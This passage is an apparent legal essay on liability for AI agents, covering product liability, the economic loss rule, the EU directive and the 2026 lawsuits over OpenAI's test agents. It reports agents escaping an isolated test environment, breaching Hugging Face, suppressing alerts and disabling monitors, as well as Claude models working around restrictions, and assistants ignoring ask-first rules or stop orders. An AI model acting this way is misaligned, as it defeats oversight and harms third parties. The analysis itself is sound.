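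On 21 May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, so the judge separated the app's design from the content of its conversations. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, did not let users exclude indecent content and gave its characters human mannerisms. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from design defects like these. She relied partly on a Florida decision about a Lyft driver who hit someone, allegedly because the Lyft app had distracted him. On free speech, she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

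Lawyers disagree about how much the order settled. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reads it as a rejection of the claim that software can never be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The order supports both readings because the judge rejected the blanket defence but was assuming that Garcia's allegations were true, and no jury tested them. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case.

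Other claimants have taken up the theory. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits alleging psychological harm from ChatGPT, according to National Law Review. In March, a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the court declined to extend product liability to social media platforms.

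An AI agent should be easier to classify as a product than a chatbot. A chatbot causes harm through a person who reads its words and responds to them, so the defendant can argue that the claim is really about ideas, or that the person's own decision caused the harm. PocketOS lost its database because a computer carried out a command, without anyone having to believe what the agent said. The deletion request also expressed no opinion that free-speech law would protect.

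But the chatbot cases involve deaths and psychological injury, which tort law readily compensates. The victims of coding agents have mostly lost data and money, which it compensates less readily. They may therefore lose their cases even if courts accept that the software is a product.

### When a business loses only data or revenue

The economic loss rule bars a buyer from suing in tort when a defective product causes only financial loss or damage to itself. The US Supreme Court gave the classic explanation in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Defective turbines had broken down on several supertankers, damaging only themselves, and the companies that chartered the ships sued the manufacturer for repairs and lost income. The Court held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no tort duty to prevent a product from damaging itself, because the buyer can get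 protection through a warranty, a lower price or insurance. That was a maritime case, but most states have adopted some version of the rule, which applies to both negligence and strict product liability.

A business that loses a day's sales because its agent fails to work will therefore usually have to sue under its contract. A deleted database is a harder case, because the rule does not bar claims for damage to property other than the defective product. In *Saratoga Fishing v. J.M. Martinac* (1997), a fishing boat caught fire and sank because of a defective hydraulic system. The first owner had added a skiff, a fishing net and spare parts after buying the boat, and the Supreme Court treated them as other property for which the maker could be liable.

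PocketOS could compare its database to the fishing net, because it added the data after signing up with Railway. The comparison is stronger against Cursor, whose product never included the database. If the data counts as other property, PocketOS could also claim the income it lost as a result.

The difficulty is that data is intangible, and American courts have disagreed in insurance disputes about whether losing it counts as physical damage to property. A federal court in Arizona accepted in 2000 that a loss of programming information was physical damage (*American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro*), but a federal appeals court held in 2003 that data and software are not tangible property (*America Online v. St. Paul Mercury*). Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, not tort law, so neither decision settles the matter for a company like PocketOS.

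The rule makes sense when two companies could have bargained over the risk. It makes less sense for a small customer that clicked to accept standard terms, and less still for PocketOS's own customers. Those car-rental firms had no contract with Cursor or Railway, and they could not have negotiated a warranty about software they did not know PocketOS was using.

### What changes in Europe on 9 December

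The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives a firmer answer on software. In May the EU brought its start forward by a day, so it covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Some national laws implementing it will be late. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

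Under the directive, software is a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Its developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand. The maker of a defective component, such as a model, can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

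Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. A volunteer who publishes a free assistant is therefore not liable, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be, according to the recitals of the EU law.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the vendor presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning, and its likely interaction with other products. They must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage fails to do so, as a separate guardrail program would if it let through a deletion it was meant to block.

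For most agents, the rule on updates matters even more. A manufacturer can often escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its factory, but an AI vendor can't use this defence for a fault in software it still controls. The directive treats the vendor as in control for as long as it can update the product. The vendor is therefore responsible for a dangerous update, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

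The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. Crane's post mentions a user who asked Cursor to find duplicate articles and watched it delete a dissertation and other personal data. Suppose that happened to a student in the EU in 2027, using an agent first sold that year:

1. The student shows that the claim is plausible, for instance with screenshots and the chat history. The court can then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
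2. If the vendor withholds the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also does so if the student proves that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
3. Once defectiveness is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of the defect.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, causation or both, provided the student shows that they are likely.
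5. The vendor may rebut any of these presumptions.

The disclosure order covers only evidence the vendor has, so a vendor that keeps no record of commands run on users' own machines may have little to hand over. The student would then have to rely on the obvious malfunction or on technical complexity.

The directive is much less generous about the kinds of loss it covers. Besides excluding companies, it limits what individuals can claim for.

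| What the agent does | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Causes an injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, including the cost of recovery, but there may be no financial loss if a free backup exists |
| Ruins a laptop that its owner uses for both work and leisure | Yes |
| Deletes files that the owner uses partly for work | No |
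| Spends a user's savings on the wrong purchase | No, this is pure economic loss |
| Publishes a user's private messages | Not by itself, though data-protection law may give a claim |
| Deletes a company's production database | No |

PocketOS's claim would fail for several independent reasons. It is a company, its data was for professional use, and its other losses were purely economic. A claim by a self-employed programmer who lost a client's database would also fail, because the exclusion of professional data applies to individuals too. The drivers who came to collect their cars are natural persons, but they could not claim for delay and inconvenience, which are not among the listed kinds of damage.

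The European Union says in the recitals that it excluded professional data because the directive aims to protect natural persons and because covering such data could lead to too many lawsuits. Those are reasonable aims for a consumer law, but the exclusion means that the main European reform of software liability does not cover the loss that coding agents have most publicly caused. A European company in PocketOS's position would have to rely on contract claims or national negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

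### The directive that Brussels withdrew

The European Commission also proposed a broader AI Liability Directive in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. It would have helped victims, both individuals and companies, sue for fault under national law over any damage that law recognises.

These rules would have helped a company like PocketOS less than they appear to. The disclosure rules covered only high-risk AI systems, and a coding agent is not normally one. For other systems, a court would have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the AI's output only if it found causation excessively difficult to prove. The company would still have had to prove that the defendant was at fault.

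Some members of the European Parliament want the proposal back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate on 22 October in which the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. The directive already adopted covers injuries from a defective charger or a defective agent but leaves a gap for businesses and purely financial losses, so her comparison doesn't show why the proposal is needed. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, but the Act doesn't fill that gap because it gives victims no claim for compensation.

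*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) adds that recent incidents have raised the question of harm during testing, before any commercial release. Under the new product rules, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The rules may therefore not cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory, even if it injures someone.

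### Negligence and the general-purpose model

A vendor can also be liable for ordinary negligence, whether or not its software is a product, as the verdict in *K.G.M. v. Meta* illustrates. In *Garcia*, the judge held that the defendants could owe Sewell a duty because they had created a foreseeable risk they could control by releasing the app, even though they had no special relationship with him.

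In a negligence claim, a court looks at the vendor's conduct over time, including how it tested the product and handled complaints. Railway had eleven days between another customer's accidental deletion and PocketOS's. A jury might decide that was long enough to extend an existing delay to the API, or at least to warn customers. Or it might decide that one customer's admitted mistake was no reason to drop other work. But the economic loss rule applies to negligence claims too, so a business may not recover its money even if it has strong evidence that the vendor was careless.

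Model developers can also argue that they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, which can write poetry, plan holidays or run a server. OpenAI has made a related argument in federal court about the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

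The argument is stronger in the gunman's case than it would be in the PocketOS case, because the gunman was a person who chose to commit a crime. Anthropic sells its models for writing and running code, and offers its own coding agent, so it can foresee that a model working on software will sometimes come across credentials and live data.

A developer can foresee how a model will behave without foreseeing how it will be used. Anthropic could not have known that a car-rental software company would leave a token in an unrelated file. But if a model tends to work around obstacles, every product built on it will have that tendency, and the developer can test for it without knowing who the customers will be. The argument that the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee its uses is much stronger when the danger comes from something a downstream company added, such as a badly designed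 tool.

A similar rule applies to component makers. In *Garcia*, the judge explained that a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration made the product defective. Garcia's claim against Google survived because she alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology and supplied computing services fitted to the app's needs. An allegation that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that the reasoning could extend to any company that supplies a language model for others to build on. That is possible, but the claimant would still have to prove that the model was defective or that the company took a substantial part in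 the integration.

The EU directive has much the same effect because it gives component makers a defence. A model developer is not liable if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from the company that built that product. The burden of proof is on the developer, so one that tested its model for evasive behaviour and kept the results will have a much stronger case than one that only says it could not have predicted the use.

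## What happens when the developer is also the operator?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained the models, built the environment, set the tasks and decided which safeguards to switch off, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. It cannot blame a customer for giving the agents too much access or approving the wrong command. The dispute is therefore about whether OpenAI should have expected the escape and whether it ran its tests carefully enough.

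### What OpenAI knew before the intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company explains that it left out the filters that stop its commercial models from attempting risky hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at full strength. As in the UK AI Security Institute's test, this put more weight on the remaining barriers, and OpenAI had several warnings that these were weak:

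- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unapproved channel to communicate with other agents, and saw agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about network scanning in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an internal service had broken down, responders found evidence of an intruder with administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs.
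- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents were on the internet again the next day, and they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity inside the company. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face told them its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

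California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI credits its own alert, but that alert concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's internal systems, which the company describes as separate from the events at Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might well have learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face.

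### What OpenAI could have done

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that the incident "should never have occurred". As part of its explanation, it reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier and riskier methods.

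The other part is supervision. Before July, OpenAI already used software to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

The estimate would be very strong evidence for a plaintiff because it suggests that a precaution OpenAI already used elsewhere would have prevented the loss. Railway was in a similar position because it had a 48-hour delay for website deletions. OpenAI can fairly answer that it improved its monitors after the incident, with the benefit of hindsight, and that the version it had in early July might have missed the danger.

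That answer doesn't explain the decision of 27 June, when responders had already traced the suspicious activity to the agents and someone only had to stop the run. The staff may have had an innocent reason, since network scanning during a hacking test can look like the test working as intended. OpenAI also says the leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant the agents' messages were. But American courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn at work, so poor communication between teams is a weak defence to a negligence claim and may even be evidence of negligence.

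OpenAI staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. It is building more isolated test environments and training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. As of 26 August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind.

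OpenAI calls the attack the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", and the agents did use several previously unknown flaws. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable", and he has the better argument, at least about the type of harm. OpenAI was measuring whether its models could find and exploit software flaws, so it had good reason to expect that they might find one in the test environment itself. OpenAI's stronger argument is that it had isolated the models and tested the isolation. That would have been quite persuasive in April, but it became much less so after the warnings of May and June.

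### Three lawsuits under one statute

Three groups of plaintiffs have sued in San Francisco Superior Court. Their claims are allegations, and the press accounts describe filings rather than rulings.

| Plaintiff and date | Defendants | Legal theory | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), 29 September 2026 | OpenAI | Breach of California's computer crime law, pursued as unfair competition | Injunctions and legal fees |
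| Four nonprofits, 12 November 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX | Unfair competition | An injunction |
| California's attorney general, 16 November 2026 | OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Court orders, civil penalties, restitution and surrender of profits |

All three rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can base a claim on a breach of almost any other law. But a private plaintiff can obtain only an injunction and restitution (the return of money that the defendant took from the victim), not damages.

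LASST, a legal nonprofit, bases its claim on the state's computer crime law, which punishes anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes such access. Only the computer's owner or lessee can sue for damages under that law, and LASST is neither. To use the Unfair Competition Law instead, it must show that it lost something itself. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's argument that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to brief officials and the public about the incident.

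This could be enough. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can sue if it spent staff time countering a practice that threatens its existing mission, provided it did not spend that time on the lawsuit. OpenAI might reply that briefings on AI safety are an AI safety group's normal work, so the group did not divert any staff time.

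Knowledge will be harder to prove. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but LASST must still prove the knowledge that the computer crime law requires. It therefore alleges that employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Wilful blindness usually means suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirming it. The warnings of May to July are good evidence that OpenAI staff knew that agents were getting out, but much weaker evidence that anyone suspected a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI connected that break-in to its agents only on 20 July.

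LASST also argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by making outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. This claim seems more promising because a practice can be unfair even if nobody at the company knew about a particular break-in.

The injunction LASST wants would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation. That wording mostly repeats the statute, and another accidental break-in might not violate it. An order to monitor every cybersecurity test, or to stop a run when agents reach the internet, would do more. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he hopes an injunction will push OpenAI and its competitors to change how they develop models. OpenAI called the hack a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

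### Five developers in one complaint

The four nonprofits are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Whitmer and the law firm that represents LASST are also among their lawyers. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they allege that the five developers have no reliable way to control their systems and know that the systems do not consistently act as intended. As evidence, they quote the companies' executives on the dangers of AI.

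These quotations show that the companies said publicly that they took the general risk seriously, but not which precaution each company failed to take. The incidents at the start of the complaint involve only OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google, Meta and SpaceX will probably ask what their own agents are accused of doing. A court might readily order one company to change its tests, but it would be much more hesitant to restrain a whole industry based on its executives' warnings.

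### The attorney general's case

Bonta has more evidence and stronger remedies than the nonprofits. His office announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. He alleges that OpenAI then admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he also alleges that OpenAI had made only 27 of those incidents public.

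How far the number counts against OpenAI depends on when the company learned of the incidents. If it knew of dozens before July, the attack on Hugging Face was plainly foreseeable. If it found most of them afterwards, while searching old records, they are evidence of poor monitoring but not of what it knew at the time. The seriousness of the incidents also matters, because a "loss of control" could be anything from a break-in to an agent opening a web page it was told to avoid.

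Bonta also alleges that OpenAI acted deceptively by assuring the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, when it had broken its own internal policies. A court would decide this claim by comparing what OpenAI promised with what it did, and would not have to settle whether anyone could have predicted the attack.

The deception claim may also be worth more. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). But courts can count misleading statements separately. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of surgical mesh. The total was that high because the company had sent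 out so many misleading communications.

Public nuisance is the more unusual theory. A public nuisance interferes with a right that a whole community shares, and a court can order the person responsible to remove the danger. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint manufacturers responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use despite knowing the hazard. Bonta's theory is that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet. OpenAI could answer that it has changed the tests that led to the break-in, whereas the lead paint was still on the walls when the state sued.

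Whether the danger continues may therefore decide both the nuisance claim and any request for an injunction. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's point that OpenAI disclosed in early October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This disclosure helps Bonta if the incidents happened under the new safeguards. Other incidents he could cite happened earlier than their discovery suggests. For example, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal in June, so the later discovery of that incident doesn't prove that the new safeguards failed.

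OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is a limited legal defence, because a whole industry can be careless, and it does not answer the nonprofits' suit, which names five developers. Pusateri also pointed to the published reports and the new safeguards, and said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disagrees, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

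### Why Hugging Face has not sued

None of these suits is an ordinary claim for damages, in which the victim proves its losses and asks the wrongdoer to pay. Whitmer called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said LASST had moved forward because the company was not acting. He mentioned "structural reasons" for this.

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for building cyber defences and to release the details of the hack. That computing might well be worth more to Hugging Face than any damages it could prove. Hugging Face says the intruders accessed five customer datasets but affected no other models, datasets or hosted applications that customers use.

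If Hugging Face did sue, it could choose from several imperfect claims. The computer crime law lets the owner of a computer recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, which is probably a large part of the loss. But Hugging Face would have the same difficulty as LASST in proving knowledge. A negligence claim needs no proof of knowledge, but courts are reluctant to compensate pure economic loss. OpenAI could also point out that its agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own software and used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Hugging Face might also have a contract claim under its terms of service, since OpenAI was a customer.

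Hugging Face, the victim, is not a party to the three lawsuits, which limits what they can settle. The judges may decide whether OpenAI's testing was unlawful, unfair or dangerous to the public. They will not have to calculate what the break-in cost Hugging Face or reduce that sum for Hugging Face's own part in it. Bonta asks for restitution, but OpenAI did not take the money that Hugging Face spent on the clean-up. Even if the plaintiffs won on every claim, the rulings would not give the next victim of an escaped agent a precedent on damages.

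### What investigators can find out

KQED pointed out at the time that California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the hack. The public therefore depends on what companies choose to disclose and on what officials can compel them to hand over.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were jointly demanding transparency and accountability from OpenAI. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, which it made public on 24 August in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June over other matters, asked a court on 28 September to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

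The 15 states' announcement describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model, which is doubtful because OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was for internal use and never intended for release. The difference could matter because some product liability rules apply only to products that a company has put on the market.

Bot Mutiny notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has confirmed it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential harm to consumers. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. People whose data sits on somebody else's server can do very little to avoid an escaped agent, so the FTC would probably have to focus on how serious the injury was and what the testing achieved. An investigation does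 not establish that anyone broke the law, and its main contribution may be evidence like the figure of 80 incidents, which Bonta says he got from OpenAI during his own inquiry.

### Anthropic's agents and the police tip

Anthropic has had a milder version of the same problem. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, the company reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

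In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reports that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The four nonprofits' complaint cites this incident and another in which Claude allegedly got around a paywall to read vote-count data from the state of Georgia.

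Anthropic, like OpenAI, was both developer and operator, but the question of fault differs slightly. OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet and failed. Anthropic responded to its incidents by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so at least some of them had that access by design. Anthropic would therefore have to argue that the access was reasonable because the tests needed real websites and the likely harm was small, since it cannot say that an unknown flaw defeated its isolation.

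The police are also unlikely to sue, because a tip that goes to the spam folder does them almost no harm. The crime of making a false report normally requires a person who knows the report is false. But if detectives had spent a week on the tip, or arrested someone because of it, Anthropic's testing would have received the same scrutiny as OpenAI's. The two-month delay would have looked much worse, because an early warning from Anthropic could have prevented most of the harm.

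The nonprofits quote an amended filing of 10 November 2026 for Anthropic's planned sale of shares, in which the company warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry may be able to cover. They use the warning as proof that Anthropic knows how dangerous its products are, but it is weak evidence of that. Companies must disclose serious risks to investors, and they have good reason to describe the worst case because shareholders can sue over omitted risks. The warning also does not show how likely such a catastrophe is or whether Anthropic was careless in July.

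### How far this applies to agents sold to others

What a developer learns in its own tests will matter in later disputes over the agents it sells. OpenAI has written that, without sufficient safeguards, its models can find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems. If a customer's agent later breaks into a stranger's server, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was among the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, although in a version with reduced safeguards.

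However, how often a model misbehaves in tests is a poor guide to how often it will misbehave in products. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. Another vendor that builds an agent on the same model may not get the same reduction, because it writes its own prompt and software.

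When OpenAI sells an agent, it may also be able to blame its customers, which it could not do in July. A customer chooses the agent's credentials and tasks, and may switch off the approval step. OpenAI controlled all of this in its own tests, so even if it were found careless there, it would not be liable whenever a customer's agent did something similar. A claimant would still have to identify something OpenAI did wrong, such as failing to disclose that a model it sold had a known tendency to work around obstacles.

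Monitoring is the precaution that varies most in how easily other vendors can adopt it. A vendor that runs an agent on its own servers could watch for the warning signs that OpenAI now looks for in its tests, although customers may object to having their work read. A vendor whose agent runs on the customer's computer may see very little of what it does there, and a developer that has released its model for download may see nothing at all.

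## How is a loss divided among vendor, deployer and user?

When several parties were careless, a court divides the loss by comparing what each controlled and how far each fell short of reasonable care. OpenAI controlled almost everything in its own tests, but no single party has that much control once a company sells an agent to the public.

This comparison uses Alice's case from IMDA's May 2026 paper. Her assistant broke into cloud provider Z's servers during a maintenance outage to get her card details for a midnight booking, although she had told it to ask first. A court might find that Company Y, which sold the assistant, owed Z no duty of care, in which case there would be no liability in negligence to divide. The comparison therefore assumes that the court has found that everyone involved owed a duty of care.

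### What each company controlled

Company Y designed everything around the model. IMDA's working group thought reasonable care could require Y to test how reliably the assistant followed instructions and how readily it took illegal or unsafe steps. If the results were poor, Y should have added safeguards. It should also have given users a way to supervise the assistant.

In the story, Alice repeats her ask-first rule with every new task. This suggests that the assistant had no permanent setting for it, let alone one that the software enforced, which is the strongest point against Y. A check outside the model could have held the action until Alice woke up, and the only loss would have been her missed class.

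Y's warning to Alice that the assistant "may sometimes take unexpected actions" gave her nothing to act on. The group recognised that it is hard to know which risks to name, because a general-purpose agent can go wrong in so many ways. But Y could at least have named the risks its own tests revealed.

The model developer shaped how the assistant behaved when it met an obstacle. Reasonable care by the developer could mean training the model to follow the user's instructions, building in guardrails against illegal or harmful acts, and telling companies like Y where those guardrails are weak. The group's examples of what to disclose include ways the model fails to follow instructions, how often it asks a person to confirm, and any tendency to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what people wanted.

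Suppose the developer's tests had found that the model skipped a required confirmation one time in 50 when a deadline was close. If the developer told Y, Y's failure to add a block looks worse, but if the developer kept the figure to itself, most of the blame moves back to the developer. A disclosure this specific can shift responsibility because the company that receives it can act on it, unlike a general warning that agents are unpredictable.

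The company that supplied the browser tool has the best defence, because its tool did not malfunction and clicked where the model directed it. The group thought the strength of this defence might depend on how the assistant broke in. If the assistant went through a website already known to be harmful, the company could perhaps have blocked that site. If the assistant only filled in forms on Z's own pages, the company had no obvious way to tell a break-in from a booking.

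### Whether the victim should have expected agents

Z is a victim, but it controlled its own servers. In IMDA's version, its security met the industry standard, which would normally defeat a claim that it was careless. The group asked whether a company like Z should also guard specifically against AI agents, such as with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. It thought this might depend on whether the company knew that agents used its service, or wanted them to.

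A CAPTCHA would have been a poor precaution here because it would have obstructed the assistant's ordinary visits to Alice's document, which she was entitled to allow, and might not have stopped an attack on the servers behind the page. But industry-standard security will change as more agents break into systems, and a cloud provider that ignored several such attacks on its competitors would be in a weaker position than Z.

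The customers whose files leaked controlled only where they stored their documents. It is hard to see what they did wrong.

### The reasonable non-technical user

Alice set the assistant's goal, wrote its limits and could have watched it work. Y marketed the assistant to the general public, so IMDA's group proposed judging Alice by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would have done. The group noted that the law could still vary the standard with the person, as it does for executive and non-executive company directors.

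Older English cases differ on how much skill the law expects of an amateur. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a visitor fell when a door handle fitted by the householder came off in his hand. The Court of Appeal expected the skill of a reasonably competent carpenter doing a small job of that kind, but not everything a professional would owe a paying customer, and found the householder not liable. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), however, the same court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced one. Alice is closer to the householder, because nobody needs a licence or lessons to use a personal assistant and Y sold it for everyday errands.

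She did rather well by that standard. She put a payment limit on the card, gave an example of an action that needed her approval, and repeated the rule each time. The remaining criticism is that she did not watch the agent overnight.

The group worried that constant monitoring would be a large burden. If, to use invented figures, the assistant works for two hours every night and Alice's time is worth $20 an hour, watching it would cost her 2 × 365 × $20 = $14,600 a year. Under Judge Hand's test, even if watching prevented every accident, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of a $100,000 loss were above 14.6% a year. And it would not prevent every accident, because a person with no technical training may not recognise a break-in on the screen.

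The law can reasonably require users to take easier precautions, namely sharing only what the task needs, reading approval requests before accepting them, and ceasing to use an assistant that has already done something alarming. The group's working document lists similar user mistakes, such as failing to review an action when required to.

### What personal agents ask of their users

The personal agents on sale in 2026 differ greatly in how much they leave to the user, and OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, leaves the most. According to IMDA, OpenClaw is popular partly because it is easy to use out of the box, but its built-in security controls are limited, so users should be ready to add guardrails themselves. OpenClaw's documentation says that no setup is "perfectly secure". It advises users to decide who can talk to the assistant, where it may act and what it can access, and to start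 with the minimum access that works. This advice is sound, but people attracted by the easy installation may not be able to follow it.

Even an expert user can lose control of an AI agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked OpenClaw to sort out her crowded email inbox. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she had come to trust it after it did well on a small "toy" inbox. On the real one, it began deleting messages and ignored her orders to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that she had told it to "confirm before acting". She said that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer (Krebs on Security, 2026).

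Yue believes that the larger inbox triggered compaction, which shortens the earlier conversation to fit the model's limited working memory and can drop an instruction. If so, the failure matters for Alice too, because a user can state a rule clearly and have no way of knowing that the agent no longer has it. The incident also weakens the argument that users should watch more closely, because Yue was paying attention and still needed a stop button that worked from where she was.

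OpenAI and Meta have moved some of these safeguards out of the prompt. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that keep working in the background. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, users can write Custom Rules that block an action or require approval for it, and can follow and redirect the work in an Activity View. When a Dot does research that nobody requested, it has read-only tools, and only the user can change a password. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a Dot acts.

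Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an agent, Muse, and a second agent, the Sentinel, which runs separately on the same machine. According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval, and the Sentinel asks the user for permission when needed. Meta also says users choose which apps Muse can enter and whether it can only read email or also send it.

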